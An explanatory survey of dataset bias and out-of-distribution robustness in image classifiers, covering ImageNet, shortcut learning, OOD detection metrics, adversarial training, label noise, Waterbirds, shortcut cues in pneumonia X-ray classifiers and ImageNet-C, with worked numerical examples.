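# Dataset Bias and Out-of-Distribution Robustness Tests for Image Classifiers

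## What an image classifier outputs and how it is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label for it from a fixed list. Since 2012 the best ones have been neural networks. Engineers train such a network by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. They don't write rules for what each object looks like. Any pattern that correlates with a label helps the network match it, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the object. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass, a network that relies on grass to identify cows will do well on those photographs but poorly on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

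Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the pictures in a dataset and the pictures a classifier will be used on. Researchers can study its effects with out-of-distribution robustness tests, which use pictures that differ from the training pictures in some known respect. They can also alter a picture little by little until the classifier's output changes, and then examine what had to change in the picture.

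### ImageNet

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the general to the specific, and they overlap, so a picture of a whippet could also belong under "dog". Some researchers call the full collection ImageNet-21K and others ImageNet-22K, because it has almost 22,000 classes (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023).

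ImageNet-1K is a smaller set of 1,000 classes that the organisers picked for a yearly competition. No class contains another, and the list has not changed since 2012. "ImageNet" without a suffix usually means this set. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (fifty per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so papers mostly report accuracy on the validation images. The classes are spread unevenly across subjects, and 120 of them are dog breeds.

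The organisers collected the pictures by typing the name of each class into several search engines, in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to say whether each result showed the object. Each picture that passed this check has one label, the class searched for. The organisers collected the validation and test pictures the same way, using new searches.

### From pixels to a label

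A network passes the pixels of a picture through many layers of arithmetic and ends up with a list of numbers called features, each of which measures how strongly some pattern is present. The last layer turns the features into one score per class, the logit, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For class k with logit z_k,

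p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

For example, a network could have three classes and two features, G and A. G is 1 when the ground looks like grass, A is 1 when the picture contains the outline of a large four-legged animal, and each is 0 otherwise. After training, the network's logits could be 2G + A for cow, 2G − A for sheep and −2G + 2A for camel.

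| Picture | Logits (cow, sheep, camel) | Probabilities (cow, sheep, camel) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 3, 1, 0 | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% |
| Cow on sand | 1, −1, 2 | 25.9%, 3.5%, 70.5% |
| Grass, no animal | 2, 2, −2 | 49.5%, 49.5%, 0.9% |

The network classifies the cow on sand as a camel, with some confidence. It assigns the empty field half to cow and half to sheep, because softmax must divide 100 percent among the classes the network knows. Real networks differ from this example mainly in scale. ResNet-50, a design used throughout this literature, has 2,048 unnamed features.

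Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the most probable class is the dataset's label. The ImageNet competition used a more lenient measure, top-5, which counts an answer as right if the label is among the five most probable classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that top-5 gives full credit even to the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer".

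### What a held-out test cannot show

The standard way to test a classifier is to keep some labelled pictures out of training and then count its errors on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the error rate on these test pictures estimates the error rate on further pictures from the same distribution. The test pictures must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from that distribution, and there must be enough of them. Claims about pictures from other distributions need extra assumptions.

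In a small demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position. It could also have solved the task by using shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules succeed on a test set that keeps the arrangement, so a score on such a set cannot show which one the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

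ImageNet's validation pictures are related to its training pictures in much the same way. If photographs of cows on the web tend to show grass, the cow pictures in both sets will tend to as well, and a network that detects grass will gain accuracy on both.

This problem is also called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared 50 trained copies of one network design, and 30 of another, on the ordinary test set and on harder sets with blurred, pixelated or unusually posed objects. Within each group, accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reliably correlate with accuracy on any of the harder sets, but the copies differed so little in ordinary accuracy that a correlation would have been hard to detect. For models that differ widely in quality, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from the published evidence that the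 ranking on ImageNet mostly carries over to other image sets, although the accuracy figures do not.

### Two meanings of out-of-distribution

An image is "out-of-distribution" (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the set of possible labels stays the same, as when a network trained on daytime street scenes is given night scenes. The network should still classify these images correctly. Under semantic shift, new labels appear, as in the paper's example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. None of the classifier's labels is right, so it should give no answer, or at least report low confidence.

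ImageNet-A tests whether a classifier can correctly label photographs that fooled another classifier, and ImageNet-O tests whether it can recognize that an object is outside the 1,000 classes it was trained on.

In work on detecting unknown classes, a night-time photograph of a familiar object usually counts as *in*-distribution because its class is known, even if its appearance differs from the training images. However, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the leading detection methods of the time relied heavily on changes in appearance, so they easily flagged known classes in an unfamiliar style as unknown.

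### Scoring a detector

OOD detection is the task of deciding whether a picture shows none of the known classes. The simplest detector uses only the classifier's output. It accepts a picture as "known" if the probability of the top class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is above some cut-off. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this detector as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and set the measures that most later work uses.

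Suppose a classifier is given eight pictures, five of known classes and three of unknown ones. The table lists them from highest to lowest MSP. Each row shows the result of setting the cut-off at that picture's MSP, so that the detector accepts that picture and every one above it.

| MSP | Class | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | known | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | known | 40% | 100% | 0% |
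| 0.90 | known | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.85 | unknown | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| 0.80 | known | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 0.60 | unknown | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.55 | known | 100% | 71% | 67% |
| 0.40 | unknown | 100% | 63% | 100% |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of known-class pictures that the detector accepts. Precision is the share of accepted pictures that show a known class. The false positive rate is the share of unknown-class pictures that the detector accepts.

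All of these depend on the cut-off, so researchers also use summaries that do not. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cut-off gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen known picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Here the known picture scores higher in 12 of the 15 possible pairs, so the AUC is 80 percent. A detector that scores at random has an AUC of about 50 percent.

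The false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate (FPR at 95% TPR) is the share of unknown pictures the detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept at least 95 percent of the known ones. Lower is better. With only five known pictures, the detector has to accept all five to reach 95 percent. This lowers the cut-off to 0.55, which also lets in two of the three unknown pictures, or 67 percent.

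The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on which pictures count as positives and on their share of the set. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each point where the detector finds another positive. With known pictures as the positives, the average of 100, 100, 100, 80 and 71 percent is 90 percent. With *unknown* pictures as the positives, reading the table from the bottom up, it is 76 percent. The AUC is 80 percent either way. If each known picture appeared ten times in the set, the AUC would stay the same, but the AUPR for unknown pictures would fall from 76 to 43 percent. A random detector's AUPR is about the share of positives in the set, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

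These measures depend on the order of the scores, which can be useful even when the scores themselves are absurd. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it gave an average top probability of 91 percent. Real digits tended to score even higher, and the scores separated digits from noise with an AUC of 90 percent.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered by a tiny, deliberately computed change that makes a classifier err. On ImageNet the usual rule lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person hardly notices. The main defence is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates as one optimisation inside another:

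min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its label, δ for an allowed change to the picture, L for the loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) and E for the average over the training data. The inner step searches for the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed picture correctly. Researchers call the trained network an adversarially robust model.

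The robustness is partial, and it comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong robust models. The best, a Swin-L, correctly classified 79.7 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 62.3 percent under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The robust models were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

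Robust networks also don't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, on the pictures built to make it disagree with another model. This is a harsh test, because the pictures were chosen to expose those models. But 17 robust models that weren't used to make the pictures still agreed with people only 67 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 percent of the time.

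### The labels are noisy too

An accuracy figure is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of ImageNet's test pictures by hand and found 5 errors, a label precision of 99.7 percent. Later checks have found the labels to be much less accurate.

By 2023 it was well known that roughly a fifth of ImageNet pictures show more than one of the 1,000 classes, so a classifier can correctly name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sorted the errors of 962 classifiers by cause. These missing labels explained up to 60 percent of the apparent errors. In many of the others, the classifier mistook one class for a similar one, such as a cornet for a French horn. Severe errors, which fit none of the program's categories,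 fell faster than total errors as models improved.

One of their categories, spurious correlation, bears directly on dataset bias. The program assigned an error to this category when a network named something absent from the picture that often appears with something present, such as "ski" for a ski mask in front of mountains. In the best models, these errors made up as much as 15 percent of the errors on man-made objects. The figure is rough. For one model, a panel of experts had attributed 52 errors to spurious correlations, and the program put only 7 of them in this category. The program also relied on pairs of ImageNet classes, and grass is not an ImageNet class, so it could not detect a "cow" prediction that came from grass alone.

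The most recent relabelling finds several classes in a larger share of the pictures than any earlier one did. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators draw a box around every readily visible object in the 50,000 validation pictures. The annotators could consult suggestions from AI models. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 percent of the pictures show several classes, and 3.8 percent show none. Part of the gap from 99.7 percent is probably due to the difference in the annotators' tasks. The original workers only confirmed or rejected a single name, while the new annotators could trace a picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and relabel it as a sidewinder, a different snake that looks nearly the same.

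Even careful relabellings give different results. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with one from 2020 and found that 11.1 percent of the labels are wrong according to the newer one and 15.7 percent according to the older. Their judgements of whether the label is wrong match for 86 percent of the images.

Classifiers seem to have learned some of these mistakes. Volkov and colleagues used their new labels to score EVA-02, one of the most accurate networks trained on ImageNet's labels. On single-class pictures, it got 97 percent right where the old and new labels agree and 36 percent right where they disagree. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, got 81 and 46 percent. EVA-02 did better than GPT-5.4 on the correctly labelled pictures but worse on the mislabelled ones, as one would expect if it had learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with the objects.

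Wrong labels are also more common among the images that classifiers get wrong. Guo took the 1,892 validation images whose labels none of 66 ImageNet-trained networks predicted. Of those that the new annotators could decide, 61 percent were mislabelled, so an image that every network gets wrong is more likely to be mislabelled than to be hard.

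## Dataset bias and the shortcuts classifiers learn from it, 2011 to 2020

Computer vision researchers had long built each new image dataset partly to correct the faults of earlier ones. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested how well this had worked. They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 well-known datasets, including ImageNet, and trained a classifier to name the dataset each picture came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, the classifier would do little better than the 8 percent expected from guessing. It got 39 percent of new pictures right, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures. The classifier was simple by later standards and used hand-designed summaries of each picture, but researchers have since repeated the experiment with modern neural networks.

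Some of this success came from deliberate differences between the datasets, since some held whole street scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore cropped individual cars from the images in five datasets and ran the experiment on the crops alone. The classifier identified the right dataset 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often blocked part of the car.

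### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To test whether differences between datasets affect recognition, Torralba and Efros trained systems on each of six datasets to recognize cars and people, then tested every system on all six. One task was to pick out the images that contain the object, and the other was to draw a box around it. The scores are average precision (in percent), a summary of the precision-recall curve.

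| Task | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out pictures with a car | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| Draw boxes around cars | 72.4 | 44.8 |
| Pick out pictures with a person | 43.7 | 23.4 |
| Draw boxes around people | 71.1 | 45.6 |

On average, scores fell by nearly half for image classification and by more than a third for object detection when systems were tested on datasets other than their own. These averages reflect the difficulty of the test sets as well as bias. The person classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets (33.9) than on ImageNet itself (20.7), because Caltech-101 and MSRC were easier test sets. Keeping the test set fixed and varying the training set gives a fairer comparison. In that comparison, on all six test sets and for both objects and both tasks, the system trained on the dataset's own pictures beat the average of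 the five systems trained on other datasets.

Torralba and Efros also estimated how useful a training picture is outside its own dataset. For a car detector tested on the PASCAL dataset, one LabelMe car was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL car. Modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars would take about 50,000 LabelMe cars.

Torralba and Efros point out that if a dataset contains only rear views of racing cars, no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family sedan seen from the side is a car. They also accept part of the case for blaming the algorithms instead of the data, which is that people learn to see in a limited environment too, yet cope well with new ones.

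### Where the bias comes from

Torralba and Efros name four likely sources of dataset bias, including selection, capture and label bias. Selection bias comes from how people gather pictures. A keyword search, for instance, returns only certain kinds. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the centre of the frame. When Torralba and Efros searched the web for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. Label bias arises when annotators use different names for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

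The fourth, negative set bias, had received the least attention. A car detector learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars, and no dataset can cover everything that is not a car. Torralba and Efros tested detectors on cars from their own dataset mixed with non-cars from all six datasets. Scores fell by 16 to 20 percent for the detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, but not for the one trained on ImageNet, which they attribute to the variety of ImageNet's non-car pictures. They also point out that nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, so a classifier can find boats by finding water unless the training set has many pictures of water without boats.

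Capture bias can be invisible to a person. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment in which a network was given only a blank 20×20-pixel patch of background from each picture in Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset. The network still identified the right person about 88 percent of the time, compared with less than 4 percent by chance. Such bias is strongest in datasets that a single team photographed under controlled conditions, and weaker in collections from the web.

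An early remedy was to separate what is specific to each dataset from what they all share. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) trained a model with one set of weights common to all datasets and a separate correction for each.

### Why a misleading cue can be the best rule

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95 percent of the cows on grass and 95 percent of the camels on sand. The classifier can also use the animal's shape, but some animals are far away or partly hidden, so shape alone gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the class, so a cow's shape is no harder to make out on sand than on grass.

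Sand is 19 times as common among camels as among cows (95 to 5), so sand gives odds of 19 to 1 for camel. A cow-like shape gives odds of 9 to 1 for cow (90 to 10). For a cow-like shape on sand, the odds are therefore 19 to 9 for camel, a probability of 19/28, or 68 percent. The table shows all four combinations.

| Ground | Shape looks like | Share of cows | Share of camels | Best answer | Probability it is right |
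|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Cow | 85.5% | 0.5% | Cow | 99.4% |
| Grass | Camel | 9.5% | 4.5% | Cow | 68% |
| Sand | Cow | 4.5% | 9.5% | Camel | 68% |
| Sand | Camel | 0.5% | 85.5% | Camel | 99.4% |

Suppose 95 percent of the cows in a training set stand on grass, 95 percent of the camels stand on sand, and shape alone identifies 90 percent of the animals correctly. The most accurate rule that uses both cues always answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and shape changes only its confidence. This rule gets 95 percent right on a test set like the training set but 5 percent right on one with the backgrounds reversed, while shape alone gets 90 percent right on both.

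The classifier has learned the best rule for the training distribution that these two cues allow, and more pictures of the same kind would not change it. That rule follows whichever cue is more reliable in the training data. If only 85 percent of the cows stood on grass and 85 percent of the camels on sand, the ground would give odds of less than 6 to 1, and the best rule would follow shape instead.

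### Why networks may prefer an easy cue

That calculation assumes the classifier weighs its cues as well as possible. Real networks may favour an easy cue even when a better one exists. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, cite a theoretical argument that networks pick up misleading cues because training tends to settle on simple patterns, which is called simplicity bias.

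The intuition is that training adjusts the weights mainly in response to pictures that the network still gets wrong or is unsure about. A simple pattern, such as the colour of the ground, can fix most of the errors early on. Once the network classifies those pictures correctly and confidently, they contribute little to later adjustments, so the network has little pressure to learn a harder pattern, such as the shape of the animal.

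Suppose shape in the example were right 97 percent of the time. It would then give odds of about 32 to 1, and the best rule would follow shape. A network with a strong simplicity bias might still follow the ground and score 95 percent instead of 97, and few people would take that difference as a sign of a shortcut. The demonstration with stars and moons also fits this account, because the network learned position even though shape predicted the training labels equally well.

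The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the misleading cue is the best rule, the training data or the training goal has to change. If the cue is merely easier for the network to learn, a different training method might help even with the same data and goal.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with an example from a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99 percent confidence, but its top five tags for a photograph of cattle on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

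Beery and colleagues' main experiment used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when heat or motion triggers them. No photographer chooses the scene, and the background at each location hardly changes. The researchers trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other pictures from those locations and on pictures of the same species from nine new locations in the same region.

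| Error rate | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the gap from 22 points to 11, but it also makes the whole task easier. Even on the crops, the error rate more than doubles at new locations, so the background can't be the only cause. Lighting, viewing angle and type of camera also differ between locations.

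Adding more training pictures from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at new locations. In a side experiment with cropped images, accuracy was 83.0 percent with half of the available training pictures and 83.4 percent with all of them. One would expect such a small gain if the network had already learned the best rule for those ten places.

Detecting animals carried over to new locations better than classifying them did, with average precision for drawing boxes around animals falling only from about 77 to 71 percent. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) built on this by combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region. The problem persists, and *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 pictures, alongside others from the African savanna, to test whether a model works when the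 region changes.

Other objects in the scene can mislead a network just as the ground can. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a network trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. It detected tennis rackets with 86.6 percent accuracy in pictures with a person and 41.2 percent in pictures without one. When the researchers hid the person in pictures that showed both a person and a racket, the network's prediction about the racket changed 63 percent of the time.

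### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut of this kind in medicine. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 93.1 percent on new X-rays from these two institutions and 81.5 percent on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

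The same network had an AUC of only 80.5 percent on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 73.3 percent on the NIH's alone. The 93.1 percent is higher because 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH's. The AUC is the share of pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, that the network ranks correctly. Given these rates, in roughly three quarters of the pairs the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A network can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, and got an AUC of 86.1 percent.

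A separate network correctly recognised the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. Five percent of the patients in every group had pneumonia, and only the split of these cases between the institutions varied.

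| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

As the rates became more unequal, the networks did better at the two training institutions and worse in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 9 points either way, and the decline there could be partly due to chance. The gains in the third column are much too large to be explained by chance.

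Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. The network might do well at every hospital and still miss the condition in emergency patients, who don't have a tube yet.

### Texture or shape?

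A shortcut can also lie within the object. Many researchers had assumed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, recognise objects by their shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The researchers excluded the many answers that matched neither object. In the remaining answers, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time. Three other networks chose it between 17 and 43 percent of the time.

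Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the networks' preference for texture over shape came from their design or from ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81 percent of the time, so the same design can learn to use shape if the data require it.

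Ordinary ImageNet pictures don't seem to require networks to use overall shape. The researchers also tested networks that combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels but can't use how the patches are arranged. These had a top-5 accuracy of 70 percent on ImageNet and 10 percent on the repainted version. Texture is useful evidence on ordinary pictures, and giving it up lowers accuracy on them. The ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures had a top-1 accuracy of 60.2 percent on ordinary ones, compared with 76.1 percent for the usual network. Training on both kinds of picture and then again on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7 percent.

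Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the test favoured texture for the networks, because the borrowed surface filled the background as well as the object and also carried colour and bits of shape. It may have favoured shape for the human participants, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 pictures and measured the remaining accuracy. The table gives this as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

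| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed away | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% |
| Cut into 3 × 3 pieces and shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Cut into 6 × 6 pieces and shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% |

Shuffling small pieces did by far the most damage. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the contours of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

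The two results conflict less than the titles suggest, because one experiment measures which cue a network follows when cues disagree, and the other measures how well it does when a cue is removed. The best rule for cows and camels follows the ground whenever the cues disagree, but if the ground is hidden, the classifier can use shape instead and loses only 5 points. Similarly, a network could follow texture in most conflicts and still do fairly well without it.

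The newer test has its own weaknesses. The smoothing removed only about half of the measured texture, shuffling adds false edges between the pieces, and most of the pictures were ones a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. But the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on shuffled pictures, even though shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so texture alone can't explain how it classifies ordinary pictures.

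Both experiments are consistent with a network that depends on small local patterns more than people do. Whether these patterns count as texture is partly a matter of definition. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with bottles as a "bottle" texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

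### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers rarely know exactly how strongly the background predicts the class in photographs from the web. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) controlled this by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to decide whether each bird in the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of the landbirds are on land. The test set, which has 5,794 pictures according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), divides each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds.

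The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. Average accuracy can almost completely hide a failure on one group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues weight each group in their average by its share of the training set, so a classifier that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose just over one point.

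Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of E_g [ L(θ, x, y) ].

Here g is one of the groups and E_g is the average over the training pictures in that group. As before, θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss on a picture x with label y. In practice, the method keeps a running weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so the network learns more from the groups it classifies poorly. The paper also reports training with all four groups shown equally often.

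| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| All groups shown equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO works well only if something stops the network from memorising its training images. A large network can memorise all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the method has no high-loss group to concentrate on. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early.

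Early stopping also gives some evidence about simplicity bias. After one pass through the training pictures, an ordinary network had 93.8 percent average accuracy and 6.7 percent worst-group accuracy. After 300 passes, with the other settings unchanged, the figures were 97.3 and 60.0 percent. This suggests that the network learned the background first and the birds later, although the small size of the rare groups would also have slowed its progress on them.

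One drawback of the method is that every training picture needs a group label, so someone has to suspect the shortcut in advance, though a rough guess can be enough. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. Grouping the pictures by gender gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 percent, compared with 37.8 percent for ordinary training. Grouping them by lipstick and four irrelevant traits instead still gave 78.9 percent.

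### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

Papers on these experiments use different terms for similar problems. Neuhaus and colleagues give definitions that separate a pattern in the data from its effect on a classifier. Let C_k be the set of all pictures that show class k, and S the set of all pictures that show some feature s.

- A *correlated feature* often appears with the class but can also appear without it. Grass is a correlated feature for cows.
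- A *spurious feature* is a correlated feature that the classifier has picked up as evidence for the class.
- A *harmful spurious feature* is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

A spurious feature can be harmless. People also use context to become more certain of what they see, and a network that is slightly more confident in the label "cow" when the image contains grass may never make a mistake as a result.

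Neuhaus and colleagues describe two ways in which a harmful feature causes wrong predictions. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts a class for pictures that contain the feature but no object of that class, for example "hummingbird" for a bird feeder with no bird. A *spurious shared feature* appears with two classes but more often with one of them in training. For example, fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, and a classifier that has learned to associate the jet with fireboats may classify a fountain as a fireboat.

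An ordinary test set can reveal the mistake about fountains, since each fountain that the classifier labels a fireboat counts as an error. But ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so five such errors would lower the accuracy for fountains by 10 percentage points and overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

A spurious class extension may not lower test accuracy. Its errors occur on pictures that show the feature without the object, and a test set built by searching for class names may contain no such pictures. An empty bird feeder, for example, is not one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so nobody searched for pictures of one. In the test set's hummingbird pictures, the feeder indicates the correct class, so relying on it can even raise accuracy. To detect the problem, researchers need pictures of the feature without the object.

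## Corrupted and newly collected test sets, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built a series of test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change how the pictures look. They measure how much accuracy a classifier loses under covariate shift, for example when the photographs are blurry, come from a new search, or show a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. None of them includes images that show a misleading feature without the object it usually appears with.

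### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation images, corrupted by software. It first appeared in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), but most later work cites the version in Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted copies of each of the 50,000 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions that weren't in its training data.

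Each corrupted image has the same object, label and background as its original, so any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption. The test therefore reveals little about how much a classifier relies on backgrounds, because a cow on grass is still on grass after fog is added.

Some corruptions hide the object more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E_{s,c}(f) is the top-1 error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

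CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet),

where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better.

| Network | Error on unaltered pictures | mCE | CE, brightness | CE, frosted-glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 68% | 98% |
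| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 69% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 57% | 89% |

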